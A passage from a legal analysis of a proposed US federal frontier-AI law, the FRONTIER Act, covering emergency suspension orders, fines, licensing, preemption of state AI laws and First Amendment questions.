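The bill gives the government much weaker powers to investigate for itself. It contains no subpoena power, so neither the Under Secretary nor the Attorney General could use the act to demand documents or testimony before filing a lawsuit. The documents they can get on request depend on the developer's tier. A very large developer must hand over its IVO's unredacted assessment and the supporting materials. A large developer must provide its audit report, but not the records behind it. A developer in the lowest tier doesn't have to provide anything,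 although the Under Secretary can issue regulations requiring more detail in incident reports.

Even the largest developers, which have a duty to give the government access to assessment materials, could not be fined for refusing, because Section 5 does not list refusal among the violations that bring a fine. The Attorney General would have to sue for an injunction to get the documents.

Suppose an employee of a startup in the lowest tier tells the Commerce Department that the company's frontier model gave a customer detailed help with sabotaging a water system. The Under Secretary asks for the conversation logs, and the startup refuses. The Secretary must then either suspend the model on one person's word or do nothing. A subpoena would let the government check the accusation before using a more severe power.

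Developers might object that officials could use subpoenas to harass a company or obtain its secrets. Courts offer some protection, since an agency usually needs a judge to enforce a subpoena, but the standard is lenient. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a demand is generally valid if it is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and reasonably relevant. Congress could limit subpoenas to evidence about catastrophic risk and exclude model weights, which the government can usually examine on the developer's premises.

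### Correcting a problem before it becomes an emergency

The Attorney General can ask a court to order compliance if a developer breaks the July bill's rules. But if a developer follows the rules and its model is still dangerous, the government can act only once the risk is imminent. ARI, the advocacy group that published the September letter to Senate leaders, objects that the bill lets developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. The objection is accurate for any threat short of an imminent catastrophe, unless the Under Secretary can make IVO recommendations binding, which the bill leaves unclear.

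The emergency order would be a good tool for correction. The Secretary could, for example, let a developer keep offering a model but restrict its hacking tools to customers whose identity the developer has verified. The order must describe any corrective action that would remove the risk and state the criteria for lifting the restriction. The developer can apply to have the restriction lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. But the Secretary can issue the order only for an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government can't use even the mildest restriction earlier.

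Banking law has separate procedures for urgent and ordinary problems. A regulator that finds an "unsafe or unsound practice" can order a bank to stop it, normally after a hearing. If waiting for the hearing would be too dangerous, the regulator can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately. The FRONTIER Act has only the urgent procedure. Congress could add an ordinary one for serious risks that are not yet imminent. The Under Secretary would give notice and hold a hearing before ordering a specific safeguard.

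### An emergency order, day by day

Suppose the July text were law and, on March 1, 2027, the Secretary of Commerce served a developer with a provisional order suspending its main model. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip both if the risk were too urgent to wait.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it |
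| March 4 | Last day for the Secretary to send the order to four congressional committees |
| March 11 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| April 10 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the request arrived on March 11 |
| April 15 | The provisional order expires unless a final order has replaced it |
| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 expires unless the Secretary renews it |
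| October 12 | A 90-day renewal expires |

A court can't normally review the order until the Secretary makes it final, so the developer may wait up to 45 days. The developer can cut the longest wait to 37 days by requesting a hearing immediately. If the Secretary received the request on March 1, the decision would be due by March 31 and the provisional order would expire no more than seven days later.

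The Secretary who issued the order also decides whether it was justified, so the hearing is not independent. The Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase. Federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending contractors, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. A court might apply the same low standard here.

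The bill also requires a technical assessment for a final order, but only if the Secretary has published methods for conducting assessments. A Secretary who never published methods would never need an assessment. Congress could close this gap by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

After the final order, the developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Suing doesn't pause the order. The court must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible, but it has no deadline for ruling. If the developer sued on April 15 and the court ruled a month later, the model would have been suspended for 75 days by then.

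A developer would also find it unusually hard to have an order paused while it challenges the order in court. Courts often pause a government action if the challenger will probably win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. Under the bill, the court may stay a final order "only if" it determines that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so the developer may have to win its case before it can get a pause.

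A Secretary could avoid almost all review by letting a provisional order expire, because no court can review the order until it becomes final. The bill forbids a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different, but even one can be very expensive. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, so an order stopping all its sales for 45 days would have lost it about $1.6 billion in revenue. The bill would have given the company no compensation and no chance to show a court that the order was a mistake.

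The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts, and the developer can challenge each one in court. This is a sensible way to keep an old finding from justifying a permanent ban. It would work better if the court had a deadline, since a 90-day order could expire before the court ruled.

The one exception to the wait is a claim that section 8, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer can bring that claim immediately and doesn't have to use the Washington court. The exception is consistent with *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let companies bring constitutional challenges to an agency's structure without first going through the agency's own proceedings.

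It is less clear whether the exception covers a developer that accepts the law but claims the Secretary used it to punish the company's political speech. That claim challenges a particular order, but the exception refers to the section and the Secretary's authority. The developer could argue that the Secretary has no authority to retaliate. It could also cite *Webster v. Doe* (1988), which requires Congress to speak clearly if it wants to bar constitutional claims from court. Adding "or an order issued under this section" to the exception would settle the question.

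### Acting first or going to court first

Anthropic's draft reverses the sequence by putting the court first, so the model would stay available while the judge decided.

The main argument for letting the Secretary act before going to court is speed. A developer can publish a model's weights in minutes, and a judge can't recall the copies. AI agents can also attack many networks in less time than lawyers need to write a brief. Aviation regulators routinely act first. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight on January 5, 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 of the aircraft the next day. If the agency had needed to prove a defect in court first, the planes could have kept flying in the meantime.

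The risk of error is higher for AI because an official judging a model has to predict what unknown people will do with it, whereas an inspector can look for loose bolts. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that the risk of abuse is also real. To prevent the damage from a wrongful order, a judge has to hear the evidence before the order takes effect, since a hearing 45 days later can only end damage already under way.

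Courts can act faster than this contrast suggests. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge issued a temporary restraining order within about a day and a longer injunction less than three weeks later, although much of the evidence was secret. But the government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information. A court would face the same problem if a developer published a model's weights before the hearing.

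Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary stop a model immediately for up to 14 days and requiring a court's approval for anything longer. The government could still block an imminent release of dangerous weights, and a developer would wait at most two weeks for a judge. Existing laws already allow early outside review of agency orders. A bank can challenge a temporary order in federal court within 10 days of receiving it. A pilot or airline whose certificate the aviation agency revokes in an emergency has 48 hours to ask a separate board to review whether the emergency is real, and the board must answer within five days.

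The Constitution probably doesn't require Congress to go that far. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine before any hearing. But that law required a decision within five days if the mine's operator asked for temporary relief. A developer's lawyers would argue that the FRONTIER Act's hearing comes too late because the Act allows 30 days instead of five.

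### One route for the whole government

The July bill makes section 8 "the exclusive means" by which any federal department or official, including the President, may limit a developer's work on or use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground is unenforceable, and the developer can challenge it in court immediately, sooner than it could challenge an emergency order.

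Developers would want this clause because even a 45-day wait for a judge is better for them than the rules under federal export law. That law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual right to challenge an agency in court. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

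However, the clause might not have prevented the June action, because it applies only if an imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the government's reason for acting. The government could say it wanted to keep a valuable technology from foreign rivals, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

The clause's other weakness would appear in a cyber emergency. Suppose criminals with stolen passwords use thousands of copies of a frontier model, through the developer's own service, to attack hospitals and power companies, and officials expect hundreds of deaths within a day. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order at once, but several other agencies would also want to act.

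The FBI could seize the gang's servers with a warrant, because the clause protects only the developer's activities. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect from dangerous software. But an order to stop using this model would limit the developer's deployment because of an imminent catastrophe, which the clause seems to forbid. A court might still allow the order by treating the agencies as customers who may stop using a product. Once the President declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can issue emergency orders to power companies. An order to disconnect the model would be harder to defend, though, because the companies would not have chosen to stop using it.

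The President could not order the developer to shut the model down. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who defied an express ban by Congress would have an even weaker case, except perhaps when responding to a military attack. The President could still press the Secretary of Commerce to act, and dismiss a Secretary who refused.

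The clause also gives officials a reason to understate a danger. An agency that feared $200 million in damage could use its existing powers, because that amount is below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. If it wrote that hundreds of people might die, the same action could become unenforceable. Congress could fix this by letting other agencies impose restrictions under their existing powers for 72 hours, after which the Secretary would have to adopt the restrictions or let them end. It could also exempt the government's own use of models.

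The FRONTIER Act bars courts from reading another law to allow a shutdown order unless that law "expressly refers to this section". This would conflict with Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, as Roll Call reported. One Congress can't bind a later one, so a court might still enforce Lieu's bill if its meaning were clear enough. If Congress wants both powers, it should add the cross-reference to Lieu's bill.

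### Fines, prison and juries

A developer that breaks the July bill's reporting rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Most violations of the IVO rules carry the same penalty. Violating an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day. Anyone who willfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to do so, can also be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 10 years.

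The table compares one violation's daily maximum with revenue. The first two rows use the minimum revenue for the bill's upper tiers.

| Developer | Revenue per day | $1 million fine | $10 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest "large" developer ($50 million over three years) | $46,000 | 22 days' revenue | 219 days' revenue |
| Smallest "very large" developer ($5 billion over three years) | $4.6 million | 22% of a day's revenue | 2.2 days' revenue |
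| OpenAI (about $13 billion in 2025) | $36 million | 3% | 28% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent (about $400 billion in 2025) | $1.1 billion | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The fines could bankrupt a startup but would barely affect Alphabet. A year of violating one reporting rule would cost Alphabet at most $365 million, or less than a tenth of a percent of its revenue. The European Union's AI Act avoids this by letting regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3 percent would be about $12 billion. Congress could also cap fines at a fixed sum or a share of revenue, whichever is larger.

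Daily fines are also poorly suited to open weights. A developer that published a model in defiance of an emergency order would do all the damage in one day. If it took the files down the next morning, it could argue that the violation had ended and that it owed no more than $10 million, even though copies were still spreading. Prison is a stronger deterrent in this case because a company can't serve a prison sentence on an executive's behalf.

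However, the criminal penalty has a constitutional problem. It covers provisional orders as well as final ones. If a provisional order expired without becoming final, an executive could go to prison for violating an order that no court could have reviewed. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government can't use an administrative decision to prove an element of a crime if the defendant had no meaningful chance of judicial review. Letting courts review any order that a prosecution depends on would solve the problem.

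The Under Secretary can't impose fines, so the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general must sue for them. This avoids the problem in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury, because a fine meant to punish is a type of remedy that courts of law traditionally imposed. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the jury decides whether the defendant is liable, and the judge can set the amount.

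Going to court is slower, and it leaves the Under Secretary dependent on prosecutors who may have other priorities. Jurors would also have to decide technical questions, such as whether a developer had lost control of a model. But these problems would be hard to avoid under the other texts too. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "civil penalties for violations", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. If the agency imposed those penalties itself, the first company it fined would probably cite *Jarkesy* to challenge the fine. The right to a jury generally doesn't apply to orders to stop or change a model, because they don't demand money.

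### Approval before release

Under a licensing law, a developer must justify releasing a model and get a license before selling it. If the agency can only issue emergency orders, the model can go on sale unless the government justifies stopping it. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear or the agency is slow.

The July FRONTIER Act bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This requirement resembles a license but isn't one, because the Under Secretary has no power to reject a complete statement on the grounds that the model is dangerous. The specific penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day.

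Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a real license, which Hashim and colleagues see as formalizing the Trump administration's current practice.

That practice began with a voluntary program. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 in June. The order led to a process for reviewing frontier models, with a deadline in late July. On August 4, Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (D-NY) and other Democrats asked the White House to explain its "current policy and approach to limiting access to advanced AI models", according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026).

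The resulting framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* on the legal site Lawfare, calls it a de facto licensing system and lists what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

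The Center for American Progress quotes the one public piece of the framework's wording, which describes covered models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This resembles the European definition of high-impact capabilities, but it leaves open what date "today's" refers to and how anyone would measure a match. If "today's" means the date of the framework, almost every new leading model will soon qualify. If the comparison moves forward with the technology, a model slightly weaker than the current best is exempt, however dangerous it is.

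The center calls the system "voluntary" in name only, because the June export controls showed what the government could do to a company's models. That is a fair inference, but the center often criticizes the administration. Its account is also not independent of Conner's, since Conner has worked there on technology policy. The demands have since grown. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

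A statutory license would be better for developers than the present system in some ways. Congress could publish the criteria, set a deadline for decisions and let a rejected developer go to court. The present system offers none of these protections reliably, and a future president could drop it or use it against a disfavored company. A license would also give the public the closer examination of models before deployment requested in the September letter published by ARI.

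The case against licensing is that it would delay useful models along with dangerous ones, and that large companies could withstand the delay more easily than small ones. The office would also be biased toward refusing licenses, because officials who approve a model that later contributes to deaths will face hearings, while few people will notice a medical discovery that came six months late. Understaffing would make both problems worse.

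The effect of a licensing law depends heavily on what happens when the agency misses its deadline, as chemicals law shows. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, and could usually go ahead if the agency did nothing. In 2016 Congress required the EPA to make a decision on each chemical before production could begin. The agency has since missed the 90-day deadline in many cases, and companies have had to wait. If AI models were approved automatically at the deadline, a president could avoid licensing them by leaving the licensing office empty, but if they were refused automatically, an empty office could stop the whole industry. Congress could instead let an assigned IVO grant provisional approval when the government misses the deadline, except for models with open weights, because weights can't be withdrawn once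 released.

A licensing law also needs a rule for updates. If every change needed approval, a developer that found a flaw in its safeguards might have to wait for permission to fix it. The law could let developers make changes that only reduce risk without prior approval, provided they notify the agency afterwards.

Approval before release also does not cover a model that a developer keeps for itself. The SAFE AI draft addresses this by having government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment.

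## What federal definitions leave to the states

A federal law can restrict state regulation of companies on which it imposes no duties itself. The July U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act imposes duties on frontier developers, but section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on "artificial intelligence developers", a much larger group. It includes any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, unless the entity only deploys the model. The definition has no minimum for computing power, revenue or spending, so a hospital that trains a small model to read X-rays is an artificial intelligence developer.

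The bar covers three subjects:

- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risks and what its tests for them found;
- audits and other outside assessments of that work;
- reports to governments about safety and security incidents.

### A developer that neither government regulates

A company whose model was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, half the federal threshold, does not have to file federal reports or undergo federal audits, even if the model provides unpublished information that helps with making a nerve agent. Suppose Massachusetts then requires developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations to publish their models' test results on chemical weapons, hire an auditor and report serious incidents to the state. Read literally, section 9 blocks all three requirements.

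The company would not escape any current duty because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the California, New York and Illinois laws also start at 10^26 operations. But the states would lose the power to set a lower threshold. The Under Secretary can also raise the federal threshold, which would widen the gap. If it rose to 10^27, a company with a model trained on 3 × 10^26 operations would lose its federal duties but remain an artificial intelligence developer, protected from state rules.

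Some supporters may want this result. In a release from the Office of Representative Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill because it would oversee the few companies at the frontier and "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone". That approach is sensible for the hospital but harder to defend for the nerve-agent model.

### The narrower reading

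The best argument against the literal reading starts with the definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers only risks from a frontier developer's frontier model. Section 9 limits the subjects of disclosure and auditing to catastrophic risks. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can't pose a catastrophic risk under this definition, even if it could help kill many people. Massachusetts could therefore require the test results and the audit. The headings of all three subjects also begin with "Frontier AI", and the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the section "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies".

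This argument is weaker for incident reports. That part of section 9 covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and uses the undefined term "catastrophic harm" instead of "catastrophic risk". Only the heading suggests a limit to frontier models, and courts don't let a heading override clear text. The company could also argue that Congress would not have defined developers so broadly if it meant only frontier developers. A court would not start with a presumption in the state's favor, because the Supreme Court said in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) that it applies none when a statute has an express preemption clause.

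A court could therefore let Massachusetts require an audit but not an incident report, although the report is much cheaper. Congress could prevent this by limiting section 9 to frontier developers and their frontier models.

The word "new" creates a separate ambiguity. If it means "adopted after this act", the clause blocks only later state laws and leaves the existing California, New York and Illinois laws in force. If it means "beyond what this act requires", states can keep rules that duplicate the federal ones but not stricter rules. The sponsors' summary says the clause is "aimed at" the three existing laws, which counts against the first meaning, but a court might give more weight to the text. Massachusetts's law would be blocked under either meaning, because it is later than the federal act and goes beyond it.

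Section 9 also preserves states' power to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases. Massachusetts could sue the company under ordinary consumer protection law or refuse to buy its model without an audit. But a state can't impose duties on developers about training, evaluation or release by regulating the businesses that deploy AI.

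State whistleblower laws would probably survive too, because section 9 covers disclosure "by a developer", not by its employees. That matters because the July bill has no whistleblower protections of its own.

The three subjects, which are disclosure, audits and incident reports, do not include direct limits on models. On a literal reading, Massachusetts could arguably forbid the company to release a model that helps make nerve agents, even though it could not require the company to disclose its test results. The company could reply that such a ban conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole.

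### Three designs for preemption

| Text | State laws displaced | Could a state regulate the 5 × 10^25 developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model, for three years | Not its training or its testing before release |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no expiry date | Doubtful, especially for incident reports |
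| November 2026 texts | Laws less protective than the federal minimum | Yes, if wider coverage counts as more protective |

The June draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding before release whether a model is safe enough. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) expects courts to consider what a state law does, whatever the state calls it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court did not let California regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of their meat. Bullock concludes that the draft would displace much more than the frontier safety laws, including a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data but "federalize" the frontier laws. Roll Call noted that the draft makes no such distinction.

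The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its bar on state laws (section 9) is permanent and starts immediately. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until August 28 to set up the system for reporting incidents, and large developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish safety frameworks. If the sponsors are right that section 9 displaces SB 53, California would have to stop enforcing its framework requirement a year before the federal one began. AVERI, a research institute that studies AI auditing, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

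Trahan's November revision switches to "floor preemption", which lets more protective state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would also keep stronger state laws. The idea has some Republican support, since Sen. Marsha Blackburn's (R-TN) bill would displace state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*.

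A federal minimum works only if the statute defines "more protective." A state might require incident reports within 24 hours instead of the July bill's 72, but only when someone has been injured. That rule would set a shorter deadline but cover fewer incidents. Federal medical privacy rules preserve "more stringent" state laws and list what counts, such as giving patients greater access to their records. An AI law could do the same and compare state and federal rules one provision at a time. It should also say that covering more developers counts as more protective, or the 5 × 10^25 developer could argue that the state has no power over it.

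### One national rule or a federal minimum

Supporters of a single rule argue that companies can't build a national product under 50 sets of requirements. President Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Ripon Advance reported that the sponsors of the July bill also wanted uniform standards instead of a patchwork of state rules.

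The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the effect of preempting three similar frontier laws that bind a handful of developers.

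A better argument for federal rules is that states lack the staff and expertise to oversee frontier developers. Bullock points to Illinois, whose law requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing the least trouble. The Commerce Department could set standards that prevent this. The lack of state capacity is a reason to add federal rules, but it justifies removing state rules only once the federal ones work. Bullock would accept federal duties that each replace state duties of the same kind, but opposed the June draft because its preemption went much further.

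Supporters of a federal minimum distrust that trade. The September letter published by ARI says that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Brad Carson, the group's president, argued that the June draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling" and that states had protected families while Congress stalled. Bullock says that states will probably pass laws from 2027 through 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026, whereas Congress might leave a 2026 framework in place indefinitely. Three states have passed frontier safety laws so far and Congress has passed none, which supports this concern.

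The main drawback of a federal minimum is that one large state could set policy for the whole country, because a developer can't sensibly train a different model for each state. This is a serious objection to state limits on how companies train or release models, but a much weaker one to state reporting rules, since a company can send the same document to several governments. If Congress wants uniformity where it matters most, the July bill preempts the wrong subjects, because it restricts state reporting rules and may leave states free to limit the models themselves.

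### Suits by state attorneys general

The July bill lets states help enforce the federal duties. A state attorney general can opt in to receive developers' incident reports and their summaries of risks from internal use. A separate opt-in covers IVOs' assessments and any violations that IVOs refer for enforcement. Attorneys general who opt in can sue for civil penalties and injunctions under the corresponding part of the act, but only the US Attorney General can enforce an emergency order.

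An Under Secretary who opposed state involvement might be able to block it by not issuing regulations. The bill lets attorneys general opt in "pursuant to the regulations" of the Under Secretary, but another section says only that the Under Secretary "may" write them. Without them, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in and so none could sue. Congress could fix this by letting states opt in by letter until the regulations are ready.

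If California opts in and a developer files an incident report 60 days late, the developer could owe up to $60 million in penalties. California must normally notify the US Attorney General before suing, but if that isn't feasible, it can give notice when it files the suit. The US Attorney General can join the case and appeal.

If the federal government has sued over the late report, California can't sue over the same violation while that case is pending. It can still sue over a different one, such as a false transparency report. If California sued first, a later federal suit would pause the state's case on any violations both suits cover. The state's case would resume if a court dismissed the federal suit without a binding decision on the merits.

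The bill does not specify what happens after a settlement. The Justice Department could sue over the late report, settle for $1 million and agree to a dismissal that bars further claims. The developer would argue that the settlement was a binding resolution that ended California's case. An administration could use such a settlement to protect a company it favored. The Clean Water Act reduces a similar risk by blocking private suits only when the government is "diligently" prosecuting its own case. Congress could add that condition here and let the state object to a settlement.

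### If a court strikes down the transparency duties

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has considerable freedom to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. That description covers a model's release date and supported languages, but it may not cover a developer's opinion of whether its model could cause a catastrophe.

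Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California would help a developer challenge the bill. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Businesses had to give those assessments to the state on request, so a court may still block a reporting requirement when the reports are kept from the public.

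The government could answer that both laws pressed companies to take positions on which lawful speech is harmful, while the FRONTIER Act concerns weapons, hacking and loss of control. The government's interest in preventing mass deaths is also unusually strong. A court might uphold the whole act on that basis. The most vulnerable parts are the duties to publish a safety framework and the results of risk assessments. The duty to report incidents is less vulnerable because the reports mostly describe events.

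If a court struck down only the publication duties, it would have to decide whether the rest of the act survives, a question lawyers call severability. The July bill has no severability clause, but the Supreme Court said in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987) that the lack of one creates no presumption against keeping the rest of a law. Courts normally keep the valid parts unless it is evident that Congress would not have enacted them alone. Section 9 would therefore probably survive and prevent states from filling the gap.

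A state could argue that Congress never meant to give developers preemption without the publication duties. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down an entire sports-betting law because it concluded that Congress would not have wanted the remaining parts alone. The sponsors' summary, which ties preemption to the act's own functions, would support the state. But the audits, incident reports and emergency orders would still work without the publication duties, so a court could easily find that Congress would have wanted to keep the rest.

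The states would lose less than it first appears, because the First Amendment binds them too. A ruling against the federal publication duties would put similar duties in SB 53 in doubt. A state might respond with a narrower rule that requires developers to disclose only which tests they ran. That rule could satisfy the First Amendment, but Section 9 would still block it.

An ordinary severability clause would make this problem worse, because it would tell courts to keep section 9. Congress should instead provide that section 9 displaces a state duty only while a corresponding federal duty is in force and applies to the developer. States could then act if a court blocked the federal duty, if the duty had not yet taken effect, or if a developer's model fell below the federal threshold.
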